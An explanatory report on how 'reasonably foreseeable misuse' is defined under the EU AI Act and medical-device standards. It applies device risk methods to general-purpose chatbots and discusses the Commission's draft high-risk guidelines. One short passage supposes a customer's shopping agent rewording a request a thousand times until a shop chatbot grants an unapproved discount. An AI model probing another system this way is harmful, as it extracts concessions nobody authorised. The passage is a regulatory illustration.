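# Defining reasonably foreseeable misuse for general-purpose AI products

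## What "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a product in a way that its maker did not intend but could have predicted. The term comes from safety rules for physical products such as machinery and medical devices. The European Union carried it over into its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

Suppose a garden centre puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about stock, delivery and opening hours. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Customers can type whatever they like. One evening a customer writes that their dog has eaten some of the shop's slug pellets and asks whether it is safe to wait until morning to call a vet. The owner never thought of the chatbot as a source of veterinary advice, but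 the model will probably answer anyway, and if the answer is wrong the dog may die. Should the owner have planned for this question?

The owner arguably should have foreseen questions about dogs eating the pellets. The shop sells them, many gardeners keep dogs, and an empty text box encourages people to ask questions. But similar reasoning would cover a child who has swallowed berries, a dispute with a neighbour over a hedge and many other situations, and no owner could list them all.

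### Two definitions

The EU's definition is point 13 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*. The medical-device industry has its own in clause 3.15 of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. That definition first appeared in the 2019 edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in March 2025. The two are close relatives:

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 3(13) | ISO 14971, clause 3.15 |
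|---|---|---|
| Outside what? | use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" | use "in a way not intended by the manufacturer" |
| Arising from what? | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | "readily predictable human behaviour" |
| Other machines | "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" | no mention |
| The user's intentions | no mention | a note covers both intentional and unintentional misuse |

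Both definitions depend on a purpose that a use can fall outside. Under the AI Act, the provider sets this purpose. The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Its advertising and sales statements count as evidence of the intended purpose alongside the instructions and technical documents, so it cannot settle the purpose in the small print alone. If the garden centre promotes its chatbot as an expert on everything in the garden, the slug-pellet question looks more like ordinary use.

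ISO's counterpart, "intended use", is usually much more detailed. It typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the kind of user and the place of use. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, treats any use beyond this description as misuse. This approach works well when the description is that specific.

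The test of predictability is looser. The AI Act's definition is nearly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. *Recital 65*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, helps somewhat. (A recital is an introductory passage in an EU law that guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.) It uses ISO's phrase, "readily predictable human behaviour", and ties the prediction to the particular system's characteristics and use. The US Food and Drug Administration uses almost the same wording for a category of device problems, according to CISMeF's *Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse*, an entry in a medical vocabulary kept at Rouen University Hospital.

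The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, sees no sharp line between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse and thinks probability decides. In its examples, the maker of a blood glucose meter should expect a patient to share the lancets with relatives, although the instructions restrict each lancet to a single use, but the maker of a disposable scalpel for general surgery need not expect a surgeon to try it in experimental microsurgery on nerves. The institute also counts any action that has already happened once as reasonably foreseeable. That rule is demanding for a glucose meter, and for a chatbot with millions of users it would cover almost any misuse, because somebody has tried nearly everything. The recital's narrower focus on the particular system therefore seems a better guide.

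Only the AI Act's definition covers interaction with other systems. A customer might send a shopping agent, an AI program that acts on a person's behalf, to negotiate with the garden centre's chatbot. The agent could ask the same question a thousand times in slightly different words until it got a discount that no employee had approved. ISO's wording would fit this case poorly because no human behaved unexpectedly at the moment of the misuse.

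### Misuse without bad intentions

In everyday speech, "misuse" suggests bad intent, and much writing on AI policy uses the word the same way. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), an early and influential paper on the subject, is about people who use AI to do harm, for instance through fraud or harmful fake images. It discusses how to stop them and whether doing so justifies restricting what a model can do.

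Safety engineers count well-meant conduct as misuse too, including that of the customer with the sick dog and the patient who shares lancets. ISO's note on the definition includes both lay and professional users. The Johner Institute warns that many people wrongly assume misuse implies bad intentions. Device makers divide such conduct into use error, roughly an honest slip, and abnormal use, a deliberate departure from normal use that the design of the controls cannot reasonably prevent.

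In this report, "misuse" has the wider meaning that engineers give it, which covers mistakes, misplaced trust and improvisation as well as malice. "Deliberate misuse" means misuse by someone who intends to cause harm.

The wider meaning includes some deliberate acts, but there is some disagreement about how many. Van Vroonhoven would usually exclude sabotage because no maker can foresee it, but concedes that this is not a fixed rule, since companies can reasonably expect hackers. EU lawmakers have gone further in at least one area. A recital on AI-made sexual images in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, counts predictable ways around a product's safeguards as foreseeable misuse, provided they need no significant technical modification. A provider therefore cannot assume that it did not have to foresee a user's conduct just because the user acted in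 bad faith.

### Who has to plan for it

The slug-pellet conversation involves at least three parties: the company that made the model, the company that turned it into a shop assistant, and the customer. People in the AI industry usually call the second company the deployer, because it puts a model into a product or service for others. The word has that meaning here.

The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for whoever uses an AI system under its own authority. The garden centre's legal role depends on how it got its chatbot. If it commissioned one and runs it under its own name, it is a provider, even though another firm made the underlying model. The Act calls a provider that builds a model into a system a "downstream provider". If the garden centre subscribes to a ready-made assistant that a software firm sells under its own brand, the software firm is the provider and the garden centre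 is a deployer in the Act's sense. The customer is neither, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The definition of foreseeable misuse refers to the use of an AI *system*, so the duty to plan for it falls mainly on the company that provides the finished product. A separate chapter of the Act covers makers of general-purpose models. Their cooperation still matters because a product company may know little about how the model inside its product fails. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must also help the new provider, for example by passing on known failure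 modes, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be changed in this way.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The Act's detailed duties on foreseeable misuse apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants (Annex III lists these uses). Others are high-risk because they form part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I lists those laws). A garden centre's chatbot is not normally high-risk on either ground.

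A company might build a system that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and some managers might be tempted to use it to rank their existing staff when they plan redundancies. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when customers use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include the redundancy rankings.

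The Act is less clear about what the provider must do after that evaluation, but it seems to require measures against misuse risks too. Article 9(2)(d) calls for measures against the risks identified under point (a), which concerns intended use only. On a literal reading, the provider must study the redundancy problem but may then leave it alone. However, Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which include misuse risks, as far as technically feasible. Recital 65 also points towards measures for both kinds of risk. The legal scholar Fabian Teichmann, in *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. A provider that evaluated a serious misuse risk and then did nothing would therefore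 be in a weak legal position.

Even on the broader reading, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The recital encourages providers to consider giving a system extra training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse, but doesn't require it. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its standard doesn't specify the levels either.

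Warnings go to the provider's business customers. Under *Article 13*, in the Commission's edition, the instructions for use must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance of misuse that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions for the ranking system would thus explain what can go wrong if managers apply it to redundancies. *Article 26*, also in the Commission's edition, then sets out the employer's part as a deployer in the Act's sense. The employer must:

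- take measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the instructions
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if following the instructions may itself create a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

This arrangement makes sense when a trained employee stands between the system and the person it affects. It works poorly for a consumer chatbot, where the user is often the person at risk and has never seen any instructions.

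None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. As of October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updates. Companies therefore have no finished European standard for applying the definition of foreseeable misuse to AI.

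### Why general-purpose products are difficult

The maker of a glucose meter can list everything the meter does and look for ways people might get each step wrong. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI product because it has, in the AI Act's terms, the capability "to serve a variety of purposes", and when input is open-ended, the user picks the purpose with each message.

When a product has no short list of functions, its intended purpose is hard to state both honestly and precisely. "Help with everyday tasks" is honest, but it covers medical questions, tax returns and love letters, which leaves very little to count as misuse.

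A provider that describes its product's purpose vaguely may still be responsible for its risks. If nearly every use is intended, nearly every risk comes from intended use, where the duty to act under Article 9 is clearest. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A provider that never mentions recruitment might hope to avoid the rules even though recruiters use its product every day.

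Companies often try to clarify the line between intended use and misuse with a usage policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with an AI product. A ban on medical questions, for example, helps place them outside the intended purpose. It also suggests that someone at the company expected people to ask them. But lawyers write long lists of prohibitions as a precaution, so an item may not reflect any real view about how common that use will be.

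### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI products that have harmed someone tend to run three questions together:

1. Was the use outside the intended purpose?
2. Was it predictable?
3. Did the company have to prevent it?

A company that points to its usage policy addresses only the product's intended purpose. A critic who replies that everyone knew people would misuse the product has shown that the misuse was predictable, but must still show that the company had a duty to act.

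A use can meet some parts of the definition but not others. Asking the garden centre's chatbot for a poem about tulips is outside its purpose and easy to predict, but there is no harm to prevent. If the owner also offers product advice through the chatbot and it gives the wrong dilution for a weedkiller, that is a product failure rather than misuse by the customer, and responsibility for it is usually simpler to assign.

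The slug-pellet question is harder. It falls outside a purpose limited to stock and deliveries, though less clearly if the shop advertised gardening advice, and it was fairly predictable for a shop that sells the pellets. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not oblige the owner to do anything about it, but liability law might, probably depending largely on what prevention involved. The owner could easily add a fixed reply that sends every question about poisoning to a vet or an emergency line, which would catch most such messages, but could not guarantee that the model will never give bad advice about an animal.

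## How medical-device makers analyse errors and misuse

Medical-device makers use two international standards to plan for misuse. ISO 14971 covers every kind of risk from a device, including electrical faults, infection and weak data security. A companion document, ISO/TR 24971, explains how to apply it. IEC 62366-1 covers only the risks that arise when people operate the device. ISO wrote this standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, and it consists of a 2015 text and a 2020 amendment.

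The US regulator, the FDA, recommends much the same method to companies that want to sell devices there. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains the method with many examples.

### Correct use, use error and abnormal use

IEC 62366-1 divides all use of a device into normal use and abnormal use. Normal use includes both use error and correct use, in which the user follows the instructions or accepted practice. The FDA defines a use error as an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must be at least potentially harmful, and a device fault must not be its only cause. A nurse who misreads a dim display and sets the wrong dose has made a use error.

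It makes sense to count these errors as normal use, because people who are trying to use a device properly will sometimes misread, forget or misunderstand things. If a maker plans only for users who make no mistakes, its device will end up hurting some people. The standard also uses the term "use error" rather than "user error", which leaves open whether the person or the design was at fault.

Use is abnormal only if the user's act or omission is deliberate, violates normal use, and is "beyond any further reasonable means of user interface-related risk ..." by the manufacturer. The standard's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute adds the example of a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's safety alarms because they are distracting.

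The institute cannot see why the committee included the condition about control. The condition has the awkward effect of making abnormal use depend on what the maker could have done as well as on what the user did. Suppose a patient shares lancets with relatives against the instructions. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, describes a lancet whose blade springs back after one use and then no longer works. If a maker can build such a lancet at reasonable cost, sharing is no longer beyond the maker's control and arguably no longer abnormal use, so the category shrinks as designs improve.

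### How the two standards fit together

ISO 14971 has no concept of abnormal use and distinguishes only between misuse that is reasonably foreseeable and misuse that is not. Figure A.4 of IEC 62366-1 shows how the two schemes relate. Predictable use errors count as foreseeable misuse, so the nurse's mistake is "normal use" under IEC 62366-1 and "misuse" under ISO 14971. ISO 14971 also covers predictable abnormal use, but neither standard requires makers to consider abnormal use that cannot be predicted.

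In *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, the risk-management specialist Naveen Agarwal (2023) sees a significant gap in how companies deal with foreseeable misuse. They commonly follow IEC 62366-1, which handles only use error. They can use it to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. In Agarwal's example, the FDA warned that surgeons were increasingly using surgical mesh in breast surgery, although it had not cleared or approved any mesh for that purpose. The surgeons acted deliberately, but they were exercising professional judgement and meant no harm. A manufacturer that relied on IEC 62366-1 alone could note the practice without assessing or reducing its risks.

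ISO 14971 still requires the maker to include predictable abnormal use in the risk analysis and to take appropriate measures. For example, the Johner Institute says the maker must consider the sharing of lancets in its risk management but need not write a use scenario for it. ISO 14971 doesn't give a detailed method for analysing such use, but clause 5.2 of ISO/TR 24971 partly makes up for this by discussing abnormal use as a form of foreseeable misuse and giving examples.

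The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set the limits of foreseeable misuse differently. Their paper for standards writers in all industries, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), compares IEC's abnormal use to abuse, meaning use in bad faith or use that nobody could have anticipated. It places abuse outside foreseeable misuse, so makers can generally ignore it, except in fields such as security. On that reading, hardly any abnormal use would count as foreseeable misuse. But the comparison seems too broad for medical devices. Patients who share lancets are deliberately disregarding a safety instruction, but they break no law and usually mean well. The paper also offers no binding definitions, whereas ISO's definition expressly covers intentional misuse.

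### From the use specification to the use scenario

Suppose a company sells an app in the United States that calculates insulin doses. Users measure their blood glucose with a separate meter and type the number into the app. The app expects milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual American unit, but Britain and many other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Since 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL, a user who moves from London to Chicago and keeps the old meter could enter a number about 18 times too small.

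The company first writes a use specification, which describes who will use the app, for what and where. Diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves in the fingers, so the FDA advises makers of diabetes devices to include people with these problems in their tests. The specification should also mention poor light, noise and other conditions that make a screen harder to read. At this stage somebody might realise that some users will own foreign meters.

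The company then looks for known problems with similar products. The FDA suggests checking complaint files, journal articles, recall notices and its own database of device incidents, and talking to the staff who train customers. It expects makers to consider every known use error in the risk analysis and to include those that apply to the new device. In one of its hypothetical examples, which is close to the app's problem, American users enter patients' weights in pounds because nothing on the device makes clear that it accepts only kilograms.

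Task analysis comes next. The FDA divides the use of a simple glucose meter into seven tasks:

1. Insert the test strip.
2. Prick a finger.
3. Apply the blood to the strip.
4. Wait for the result.
5. Read the value.
6. Interpret the value.
7. Decide what to do next.

The app adds the task of typing in the value. For each task, the analysts ask what errors people might make, in what circumstances, what harm could result, and how the design could prevent them. They look separately at what the user has to perceive, understand and do. A user might overlook a small grey "mg/dL" beside the box. Another might see it and assume that the app converts automatically. A third might leave out the decimal point and turn 10.0 into 100, which would look like a healthy reading in mg/dL.

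The analysts turn the most worrying possibilities into hazard-related use scenarios, IEC's term for sequences of user actions and device responses that could end in harm. In one possible scenario for the app, the meter shows 10.0 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), which is too high, and the user types 10. The app treats this as 10 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, so it recommends no insulin and tells the user to take sugar immediately. The user's glucose then rises further.

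If the target is 100 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the correct dose for this user's reading of 180 mg/dL is (180 − 100) ÷ 50, or 1.6 units. For a reading of 25 mmol/L, or 450 mg/dL, it would be 7 units. The app would recommend no insulin in either case. Missing 1.6 units once is unlikely to do lasting damage, but leaving a reading of 450 mg/dL untreated could become life-threatening.

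### Why severity comes first

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The app's maker would have trouble estimating the likelihood because it does not know how many customers own foreign meters or how often they would overlook the unit. It may also have missed other errors.

The FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and notes that many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. It therefore treats severity as the more meaningful guide to which errors a maker needs to eliminate or reduce. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly or not at all would or could cause serious harm. Entering a glucose reading is a critical task, however rarely people get it wrong. Critical tasks largely correspond to the IEC's hazard-related use scenarios, according to the Johner Institute.

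Similarly, IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) lets a maker include every scenario in the final test or choose a subset by the severity of the potential harm. The maker may also combine severity with other circumstances specific to the device and the company, but none of these options lets it choose on probability alone.

This rule stops a company from dismissing a potentially fatal error by guessing that it will be rare. The disadvantage is that an error that could kill someone every week ranks no higher than one that could kill someone every century. This is tolerable for a glucose meter because using one involves few tasks, so the maker can examine all the critical ones.

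### The order of risk controls

Once the maker has found a serious risk, it has to decide what to do about it. IEC requires it to consider three kinds of risk control in a fixed order of priority, which comes from ISO 14971. For the app, they might look like this:

1. **Safe design:** the app receives the reading and its unit directly from the meter, so nobody has to type anything.
2. **Protective measures:** the app rejects implausible numbers or asks the user to choose a unit.
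3. **Safety information and training:** the manual tells users to enter readings in mg/dL only.

The FDA ranks information last because people may not have the manual to hand when they need it, and they forget what they learned in training. In its examples, a warning screen that appears at the relevant moment counts as a protective measure, while a caution in the manual counts only as information. The agency also expects makers to combine measures where one is not enough, and to provide information about any error the design cannot rule out completely.

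Protective measures need checking too. Suppose the app accepts only readings between 20 and 600 mg/dL. It would reject the entry of 10, preventing the milder scenario, but it would accept 25, although the user's true level is 450 mg/dL. It would wrongly accept every mmol/L reading from 20 upwards, equivalent to 360 mg/dL or more, when the user most needs insulin.

The maker could raise the lower limit to 34. That would catch nearly all mmol/L readings within the app's range, but it would also block genuine readings of 20 to 33 mg/dL from people who urgently need sugar. Accepting these entries and asking for the unit would probably be better. ISO devotes a separate clause to risks that control measures themselves create, as this crude range check would.

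### Early tests and the final test

Makers first test rough versions in what the IEC and the FDA both call formative evaluations. A company might show a few people a mock-up of its app and ask them to think aloud while using it. It might also watch them use a prototype without help. Employees can take part at this stage, but their familiarity with the product can make the results misleading.

The final test is stricter. Participants must represent the real users, and the company's own staff can take part only in rare cases, such as when only its technicians handle the equipment. Participants work with the final design in realistic conditions and perform every critical task. Testers may not tell them to read the instructions, or ask them to think aloud, which people don't normally do. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant goes wrong but recovers in time. Testers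 then interview the participants, partly because some never notice their mistakes.

The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If adults with diabetes, teenagers with diabetes and nurses would all use the app differently, the company would need at least 45 people to follow this advice. The figure draws on a 2003 software study by Faulkner, in which samples of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems. A test of this size can still easily miss a rare error, and the FDA warns that real problems vary in how easy they are to find.

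User tests of medical devices have no numerical pass mark, because they are meant to find the causes of errors, not to measure how common errors are. In one hypothetical example, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and no errors occur.

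The FDA wants test data showing that a maker's fix for a serious error works, so rewriting the manual or promising more training is not enough. It also does not accept a plan to fix the problem in the next version. Some risk will remain in any device. The maker may accept that risk if reducing it further is impossible or impractical and the device's benefits outweigh it.

### A slip, a shortcut and an override

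The same wrong entry can fall into different categories depending on how it happened. Suppose the company has added the question "Is this reading in mg/dL?" to the app.

| Variant | What the user does | IEC 62366-1 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Knows the right unit but absent-mindedly copies 25 from a mmol/L meter and taps "yes" | Use error | Foreseeable misuse |
| Habitual shortcut | Taps "yes" without reading, as always, but today has borrowed a mmol/L meter | Probably use error | Foreseeable misuse |
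| Deliberate override | Understands the risk, installs an altered copy of the app without the question and keeps entering mmol/L | Abnormal use | Foreseeable misuse if the maker could predict it |

The mix-up of units is the easiest case to classify, because it is now a use error whether the user failed to look at the units or never knew they differ. The standard's previous edition divided errors more finely, so analysts could argue at length over which of the two had happened. The Johner Institute cites this same mix-up as one reason for dropping the scheme. The cause still affects the remedy, since a larger label helps people who didn't look but may do little for those who think the app converts automatically.

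The shortcut is harder to classify, because IEC lists deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use. The FDA seems more reluctant to put habits in that category. In another of its hypothetical tests, several participants prick a finger without first using a disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA still calls this a use error. It accepts the remaining risk because further design changes would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

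The app's maker could not rely on that reasoning, because the user did not enter the wrong unit on purpose and a better design is available. People learn to stop reading a question when the answer is nearly always "yes". The FDA describes a similar case, in which a user ignores a genuine overheating alarm after many false ones, and first suggests reducing the false alarms. The app could ask users to choose between the two units, or ask only when the number looks suspicious.

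The override is abnormal use only because the user had to alter the software. If the app had a switch for turning the question off, the user's conduct would be within the maker's control, because the maker could remove the switch. The maker may still have some responsibility for altered software. If users openly share altered copies online, the misuse is predictable and belongs in the risk analysis under ISO 14971. The maker might then find that people alter the app because they are tired of converting their readings, in which case a mmol/L setting would remove most of the motive.

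### Revisions up to 2026

The method has changed little in recent years. The current US guidance, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), replaced the 2016 text on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the FDA updated its definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted an outline for reports. The FDA's definition of abnormal use now closely follows the IEC's, and the agency has added a definition of normal use. Medtec China had published a complaint that the differences between FDA and IEC terms confused manufacturers. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the revision as a clarification that leaves the agency's core expectations for user tests unchanged.

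A separate guidance document covers what companies should send to the FDA when they apply to sell a device. The agency finalised it in late May 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). The guidance recommends a table that lists every user task with the possible errors, the harm they could cause and its severity. The table also records the controls for each risk and the evidence that they work. Fiala and Maiorana call the table a living document, which makers should update as they discover new risks during design.

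The current version of IEC 62366-1 is the 2015 edition with its 2020 amendment. ISO and IEC have been revising the accompanying guidance, IEC 62366-2, since August 2024. On 3 August 2026, they began work on a third part, about usability engineering for medical devices that use AI and machine learning.

### What carries over to a chatbot

ISO suggests that ISO 14971 could also guide the makers of some products that count as medical devices in only some countries. Much of the method would work for the garden centre's chatbot. Before launching it, the owner could look for complaints about similar chatbots. If one of them had already given dangerous advice about a poisoned pet, it would be hard for the owner to argue that the slug-pellet question was unforeseeable.

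Ranking by severity also partly works. The owner cannot estimate how many customers will ask about poisoning, but can see that a wrong answer might kill a dog or a child, which is enough to put poisoning near the top of the list.

The order of risk controls may be the most useful part of the device makers' method. The safest design would replace the text box with a menu of questions about stock, delivery and opening hours, though the chatbot would lose much of its appeal. The fixed reply to questions about poisoning would be a protective measure. A line under the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would be safety information. An owner who relied on that line alone would be using the weakest kind of control and would need a good reason for not using the other two.

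Even task analysis partly applies to chatbots. The last three tasks the FDA lists for a glucose meter are reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do, and people do much the same with a chatbot's answer. The shop's owner could ask some customers to imagine that their dog has eaten slug pellets, watch what they type and then ask what they would do next. This might reveal whether people treat the chatbot as an expert on animals.

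### What breaks

Nobody can list every task people use a chatbot for, so its owner cannot follow the FDA's advice to test all the critical ones. Severity of harm is also less useful for narrowing the list than it is with medical devices, because questions on almost any subject could lead to serious harm in some circumstances.

The concept of a use error also becomes less clear, because it assumes that the maker expected the user to do something in particular. The app's maker expects a number in mg/dL, but a chatbot user can type any question into an empty text box. The customer with the sick dog typed a sensible question and made no mistake in operating the chatbot. If the customer made an error, it was trusting the answer.

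A chatbot also generates new text each time, and may give two customers different answers to the same question. A final test therefore covers only the conversations that took place during it, whereas the app's designers wrote all of its messages and can show every participant the same screens. The range check has no simple equivalent for a chatbot either. Software can easily compare a number with a limit, but a filter for dangerous advice has to classify sentences by their meaning, and it will sometimes be wrong.

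Open-ended input gives the maker more control in one respect, because people often tell a chatbot what they want and why. A scalpel cannot detect what a surgeon plans to do with it. A company can train the model to refuse some requests and add filters for others. Less of the deliberate misuse will therefore be "beyond any further reasonable means" of control than with a physical device, and a company should be slower to dismiss deliberate misuse as abnormal.

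Finally, the model behind the chatbot changes. Fiala and Maiorana's examples include software that detects lesions in the gut. If its maker improves the detection algorithm but leaves the user interface, users, uses and labelling unchanged, the FDA recommends only a short statement and summary, without new user-test data. But if the maker of an implanted pump replaces the monochrome screen that doctors use to program it with a colour touchscreen, the FDA expects a new user test. Replacing a chatbot's model is closer to replacing the pump's screen, even if the text box stays the same, because the FDA counts everything that a device communicates to its user as part of the interface, and the model generates the answers.

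The garden centre may not know when its supplier changes the model, and probably has few records of how the supplier developed it. ISO and IEC have a shorter procedure for user interfaces "of unknown provenance", which includes a review of information gathered since the product went on sale. A newly released model has no such history. The owner could keep a list of dangerous questions and test each new version on them before customers use it. This would catch some bad answers, but it would not show how customers act on the answers.

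## The EU's draft rule for AI products sold for any purpose

Medical-device makers begin by writing down who will use a device and for what. But companies that sell general-purpose AI assistants often advertise them for almost anything, and a purpose that vague might let the companies avoid the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this loophole. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 to explain how it interprets Article 6 of the Act, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national regulators to follow them.

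### What paragraph 12 says

Paragraph 12 of the draft covers products with many purposes. If a company presents a system as "broadly applicable" to all kinds of tasks and settings and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Everything the company writes about the product counts, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents.

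A company cannot avoid this by excluding a high-risk use in its terms of service if its overall presentation, examples or positioning effectively promote that use. It has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

The rule reaches well beyond hiring. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Marking exams or scoring people's creditworthiness could still count as an intended use of an assistant sold for any purpose except recruitment. Paragraph 12 does not apply to the garden centre's chatbot if the garden centre presents it only as a source of information about stock, delivery and opening hours, because the product is then not "broadly applicable".

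### How misuse becomes intended use

The draft keeps the Act's distinction between intended use and misuse. Normally, a predictable use outside a product's intended purpose is foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 12, however, if the company has advertised the product for everything and excluded nothing, the fact that a use is predictable is a reason to count it as intended.

Whether a use counts as intended or as misuse matters more for AI than for medical devices. The maker of a glucose meter gains little by calling the sharing of lancets misuse, because ISO 14971 covers predictable misuse anyway. Under the AI Act, the distinction can determine whether the main duties apply. If a general assistant is intended to rank job candidates, its provider must manage the system's risks, test it, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity check before selling it. If such ranking is only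 a misuse, the assistant may not be high-risk, in which case Article 9 requires nothing of the provider.

This result follows even without the draft when a company openly advertises a high-risk use. The Act already counts sales statements as evidence of the intended purpose, so a salesperson who demonstrates CV ranking to a recruitment agency weakens any later claim that ranking was misuse. Paragraph 12 mainly adds a rule for companies that advertise their products for any purpose without naming a high-risk use.

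### One assistant, several advertisements

Suppose a software company sells a general assistant to small businesses. Its terms of service prohibit customers from using the assistant to screen or rank job candidates, but its advertisements show a recruiter dragging 40 CVs into the chat window and getting back a list of the best five. Assume the company has dealt properly with every other high-risk use.

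Under the draft, this assistant is high-risk. The European Commission's chapter on Annex III gives "top 5 candidates" as an example of the relevant output. The assistant remains high-risk even though the recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

The company could change its advertisements or its exclusion:

| Advertisements | Where the company excludes candidate screening | Likely result under the draft |
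|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks CVs | Terms of service only | High-risk |
| A recruiter converts CVs to a common format | Terms of service only | Unclear |
| "Ask it anything", with no recruiters | Terms of service only | Unclear |
| "Ask it anything", with no recruiters | Nowhere | High-risk |
| "Ask it anything", with no recruiters | Terms, product page, instructions and sales material | Probably not high-risk |
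| "Write better product descriptions", with no other uses | Nowhere | Probably not high-risk |

Converting CVs to a common format is harmless in itself, since the draft treats such work as preparation as long as the system doesn't evaluate anyone. An advertisement showing this conversion therefore doesn't contradict the ban. But it shows that the company expects recruiters to upload CVs, and some of them will then ask the system which candidate is best.

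The "Ask it anything" advertisement is hard to judge because paragraph 12 can be read for or against it. An advertisement that never mentions hiring does not contradict the terms, so the company could fairly call its materials consistent. But the paragraph also calls for limits across all materials, and a short advertisement can hardly list every use in Annex III. A sensible regulator would probably look for the exclusion where business customers decide what to use the product for, such as the product page and the instructions.

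The last row shows why a narrow purpose helps. Recruiters might rank CVs with a tool sold for writing product descriptions, and the company might know that some do. That would be misuse, and perhaps foreseeable misuse, but the company has not presented the tool as suitable for everything.

Even a company that wants to stay out of recruitment could easily advertise a high-risk use by accident. In one of the draft's examples, a system writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a human recruiter has already chosen. The Commission would exempt this system because it performs a "narrow procedural task". If the system works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, because those qualifications influence who can get the job. A recruiter could use a general assistant either way, by pasting in a list of requirements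 and asking for a polished version, or by typing "write a job advert for a warehouse supervisor". Most people would see both as help with writing, and a marketing department might well demonstrate the second because it looks more impressive.

### Would every general assistant become high-risk?

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, thinks the draft goes much too far. Its July response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argued that paragraph 12 and two others "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wanted contractual limits to count, with examples of when they are sufficient. It also pointed out that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do with their systems.

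In a later paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA objects more sharply that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, because such a system can by nature do many things. BSA concludes that the draft turns a test of purpose into a "capability test" and asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

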